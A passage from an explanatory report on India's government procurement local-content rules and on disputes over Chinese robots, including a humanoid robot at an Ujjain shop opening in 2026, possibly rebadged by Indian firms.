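The price leaves out domestic sales taxes, and the imported content includes customs duties. A supplier whose product has at least 50% local content is "Class-I" and gets preference over other bidders. A supplier with between 20% and 50% can bid but gets no preference. One with less than 20% can normally bid only when the government opens a tender to suppliers worldwide. Individual ministries can set other thresholds, and the armed forces have their own rules for much of what they buy.

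Suppose two companies each offer the government a robot dog for Rs 10 lakh. One designed its robot from scratch but imports motors, chips and sensors worth Rs 6 lakh, so its local content is 40%. The other designed nothing. It imports a complete kit of parts for Rs 4 lakh, assembles it and adds a large mark-up, so its local content is 60% and it gets the preference. Competition should limit such mark-ups, but the formula counts both engineering and profit as local content.

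The rules deal better with a robot like Orion. The government clarified in 2021 that a supplier offering an imported product counts as non-local, and that the supplier can't change this by adding the cost of transport, installation or training. The seller of a renamed Go2 would therefore count as non-local.

Bidders must also declare the percentage of local content and say where in India they add the value. For contracts above Rs 10 crore, they need an auditor's certificate. The government can bar a supplier for up to two years for a false declaration.

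### The humanoid in Ujjain

A similar dispute about rebadging arose in August 2026, six months after the summit, when a sandwich shop in Ujjain, a city in central India, invited a humanoid robot to its opening. The robot arrived with bodyguards, received a tilak (a Hindu mark on the forehead) and danced for the crowd, according to Open Magazine's *Humanoid robot arrives with bodyguards, gets a tilak and steals the show* (2026). Videos of the robot spread in India and China.

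The Economic Times called the robot a "Chinese Unitree robot", and some reports suggested that an Indian company, Bidyut Innovations, had rebadged it, according to *'Dancing robot' in India shows how China's exports are reaching new markets* (2026). CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, republished this commentary by Hu Weijia from Global Times. Hu added that the details of the arrangement "remain unclear", a notable caution because Global Times had good reason to present the robot as another Unitree product under an Indian name.

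The robot's price fits a Chinese humanoid but doesn't prove it was one. Devadasan (2026), in *Rs1.2 million humanoid robot steals the spotlight as chief guest*, gives the price as Rs 12 lakh, or about $13,000 at February's exchange rate. Mani mentions Chinese humanoids priced from $12,000. Open Magazine tagged its article with Bidyut's name, which suggests the company was connected with the event, perhaps because it owned or hired the robot.

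It is therefore unconfirmed whether Unitree made the robot, whether Bidyut put its own name on it, and whether Bidyut claimed to have built it. The last point matters most, because a company that hires out a dancing robot under its own brand may not be claiming to have built it, just as a car-hire firm may put its logo on cars made by others. Galgotias University's case was much clearer, because both the robot's maker and the university's claim were on record.
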